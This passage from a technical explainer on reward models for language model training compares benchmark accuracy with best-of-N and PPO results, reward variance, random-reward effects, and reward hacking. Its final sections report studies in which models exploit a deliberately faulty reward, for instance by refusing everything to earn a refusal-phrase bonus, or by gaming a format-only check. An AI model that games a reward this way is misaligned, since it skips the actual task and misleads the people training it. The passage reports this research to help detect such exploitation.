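Benchmark accuracy also predicted how useful a reward model was for *best-of-N sampling*, the use that needs the least compute. In this method, a language model writes N responses and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. Across 113 reward models, with N = 16, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

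Training gave a different result. The experiments used PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before PPO. The table gives some of the results. The "Tulu" and "Skywork" comparisons are two public collections of human and AI judgements. The best-of-16 scores cover a different set of tasks from the PPO scores.

| Base of the reward model | Comparisons it trained on | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
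|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu RL | Both | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, with a much higher learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, with the choices reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The most accurate of the 17 reward models improved the starting model by 0.4 points, while one with an accuracy of 49.8 improved it by 6.1. Across all 17, Kendall's τ-b between accuracy and the score after PPO is −0.12, compared with 0.66 between accuracy and the best-of-16 score.

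The five worst results among the accurate reward models came from those that either had a different base from the policy or had trained on comparisons for different prompts. The second and fifth rows isolate the effect of the base, since those two reward models trained on the same comparisons with the same learning rate and number of passes. Changing the base from Tulu SFT to Llama Instruct raised accuracy by 9 points but lowered the score after PPO by 3, even though both bases were built on the same Llama 3.1 model. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the training with a smaller KL penalty.

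Nine of the reward models had a matching base model, suitable comparisons and reasonable accuracy. Their scores after PPO ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7, which is too narrow a range to rank them. Two of the nine had the same listed settings and still differed by 0.8. The benchmark distinguished these nine from three that Malik and colleagues had deliberately spoiled, but it couldn't identify the best of the nine. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a good reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

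The scores after PPO are also the best from several hyperparameter settings and several points during training. Reporting the best score suits developers who will tune carefully and stop training at the right moment, but it hides any decline with longer training. A reward model that works for a while and then fails could therefore look as good as one that keeps working.

### Why an accurate reward model can lead to slow learning

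Accuracy only measures whether the reward model ranks responses in the right order, but training also depends on how far apart the rewards are. Suppose a policy gives three responses, A, B and C, each with probability ⅓, and their true order from best to worst is A, B, C.

| | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | Variance | Push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 0.0033 |
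| Reward model 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The last column shows the first policy-gradient update to the preference for A. This update equals A's probability times the difference between A's reward and the average reward. It is 50 times as large with the less accurate reward model.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove more generally that learning is slow if a reward model gives nearly the same reward to all the responses the policy is likely to write, however accurate the model is. Their lower bound on the learning time scales as the variance of the rewards to the power −⅓, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the bound ten times as long. For best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the responses' rewards matters. This helps explain why benchmark accuracy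 predicted the best-of-16 results so much better than the PPO results.

One remedy is to multiply small rewards by a large number. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same overall scale for this reason, but a reward model with a wide range overall can still give almost equal rewards to one particular policy's responses. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) rescales the rewards for each prompt. It samples several responses, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, A would get 1.22 from both reward models. But GRPO also magnifies any errors in small differences, and it can't help if all the responses get the same reward. Mendi and Bent found that their conversation model learned nothing from prompts on which all its sampled decisions were the same, even when it was confidently wrong.

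To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses. Some came from the policy itself and some from other language models. A sixth reward model was the true reward with the differences between responses squeezed together. (The "true" reward was itself a strong reward model, standing in for human judgement.)

| Reward | Variance for this policy | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
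|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Squeezed version of the true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on each reward using RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. The squeezed reward was perfectly accurate but led to much slower improvement than less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. Similarly, in Hungry Thirsty, the exact task metric was not among the best rewards for DDQN.

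With longer training, the learned reward models lost their advantage, because the true score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The ranking of the rewards therefore depends on how long the policies are trained, and a tester who stops after one pass may prefer a reward that would rank lower after six passes.

After one pass, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in the true reward, and accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. But with only six reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The negative correlation for accuracy is also due in large part to the squeezed reward, which the researchers built to be accurate but unhelpful. The average of the variance and the accuracy predicted the improvement better than either did alone.

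The table also shows the risk of measuring accuracy on other models' responses, as public benchmarks do. Among the learned reward models, the one trained only on those responses was the most accurate on them and the least accurate on responses from the policy it was used to train.

### Why the best reward model depends on the starting model

The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to one excellent response and 0 to everything else. If a language model writes that response 10% of the time, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If another language model writes it once in a million times, the variance is about 0.000001 and it will hardly ever receive the reward. A second reward model that rewards a different excellent response could produce low variance for the first language model and high variance for the second. Razin and colleagues use such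 pairs to prove that the best reward model can differ between two starting models, even if both have the same average true reward. Similarly, an agent that explores too little may never find a sparse reward.

They then trained several starting models from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families on four public reward models, with three runs for each combination. The reward model that led to the highest true reward varied with the starting model. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every starting model. High variance speeds up learning, so that reward model produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it wasn't accurate enough for those gains to carry over to the true reward.

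### Random rewards that improved some models

Depending on the starting model, even a meaningless reward can seem to work. Shao and colleagues (2025) experimented with *verifiable rewards*, which need no reward model because a program checks whether an answer is correct. They replaced the check with random numbers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little with random rewards or got worse.

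A test with the Qwen model alone could make almost any reward look good. The useful measure is the correct reward's advantage over the random reward, which is 7.7 points. Training on a random reward is therefore an easy control for the retraining test, and the tester should run it with each starting model.

Researchers disagree about why it happened. On average, a random reward should not push a model in any direction, because it doesn't depend on the response. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which in many algorithms removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than about 20% in one update. A token with probability 0.1 reaches that limit at 0.12, but a token with probability 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Clipping therefore restricts increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, so training strengthens the model's existing tendencies. For Qwen, these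 include reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help with mathematics.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the difference between Qwen and Llama but attributed it to Qwen having already seen the MATH-500 test problems, which training helped it recall. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The paper also found that the prompt format greatly lowered the Qwen model's accuracy before training, so some of the apparent gain may have come from getting used to the format.

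A third explanation is the strength of the starting model. According to *Checking the Checkers*, supporters of this explanation calculate that clipping has too small an effect to carry a useful signal, and they report gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's responses are. Its training data doesn't appear in Qwen's published list of sources, so that data is less likely to be contaminated, but the model may still have seen MATH-500.

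*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that two versions of the same OLMo-2 model ended up with different results after training on identical stored responses with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of the model's main training on 3,896 billion tokens, and the other had trained on a further 5 billion. A strong model might benefit from random rewards simply because more of its responses are correct, so the rewards more often go to good ones. That can't explain this difference, because both versions trained on the same responses, so something about the starting model itself must matter. The extra 5 billion tokens were only 0.13% of the earlier training, which suggests that even two versions of one model can count as different learners.

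These explanations could all be partly right, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. A tester can address all of them by including a random reward, using more than one model family, and measuring the task score on problems newer than the models.

### Comparing algorithms on a reward with a known fault

The choice of algorithm also affects how much a policy exploits a faulty reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that should answer questions about images but refuse dangerous requests. As a stress test, they gave a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else, so the best policy is to refuse everything. They trained models of three sizes with GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate limits on raising and lowering probabilities. A much larger model then judged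 what share of the responses exploited the reward instead of doing the task.

| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% | 48–53% | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |

For GRPO and RLOO, the table gives the range over all three model sizes. DAPO was about as vulnerable as RLOO with the smallest model but had the lowest rate of the three algorithms with the largest. Testing only the smallest model would therefore have given the wrong idea about DAPO at 8 billion parameters.

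DAPO's lead over GRPO at that size is less certain than the gap between either of them and RLOO. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, confirming a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per algorithm. In Mendi and Bent, the differences between rewards were no larger than the variation between seeds.

Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO resists because it rescales the rewards. Suppose one response in a group of four contains the phrase and earns a reward of 5, while the other three average −1. RLOO subtracts that average from 5 and gives the response an advantage of 6. GRPO subtracts the mean of all four rewards, divides by their standard deviation, and gives it 1.7. This may be mostly a difference in scale, and running RLOO with the reward divided by 3.5 would show how much of the gap remains.

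RLOO also reached a high reward soonest in the smallest model, and GRPO took longest, so after the same number of steps the RLOO policy had gone further in maximising the faulty reward. GRPO might reach the same point with more training, which would make it slower to exploit the reward but not more robust. A tester can check this by training a policy with each algorithm until it reaches the same reward and then comparing the task scores.

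In a separate experiment with a less extreme reward that still favoured refusing, larger models exploited the reward less. The rate fell from 42.6% with 2 billion parameters to 18.3% with 32 billion. Even a small language model can refuse a request, so extra ability gives little advantage in finding this fault. Larger language models also start with better behaviour. Blocking a slip road, however, takes skill to discover, which could explain why the result seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that stronger agents can do more harm with a faulty reward. The judge still rated 54.9% of the largest model's responses as worse than before training, so the reward was not a good one even at that size.

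The starting model's family can matter as well as its size. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B didn't exploit a faulty reward even after researchers primed it to, while Qwen models of similar size did. A reward that passes with one model family may therefore still contain a fault that another family will exploit.

Yao and colleagues offer a simple diagnostic for any of these tests. They calculate the share of exploitative responses among the prompts on which the trained model earns more reward than the starting model. If this share is higher than the share over all prompts, the extra reward comes disproportionately from exploitation. It was higher for both the smallest and the largest model, even with an improved reward that also checked the answer. When the reward checked only the format of answers about charts, the average reward rose to 4.7 times its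 initial value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its initial value.
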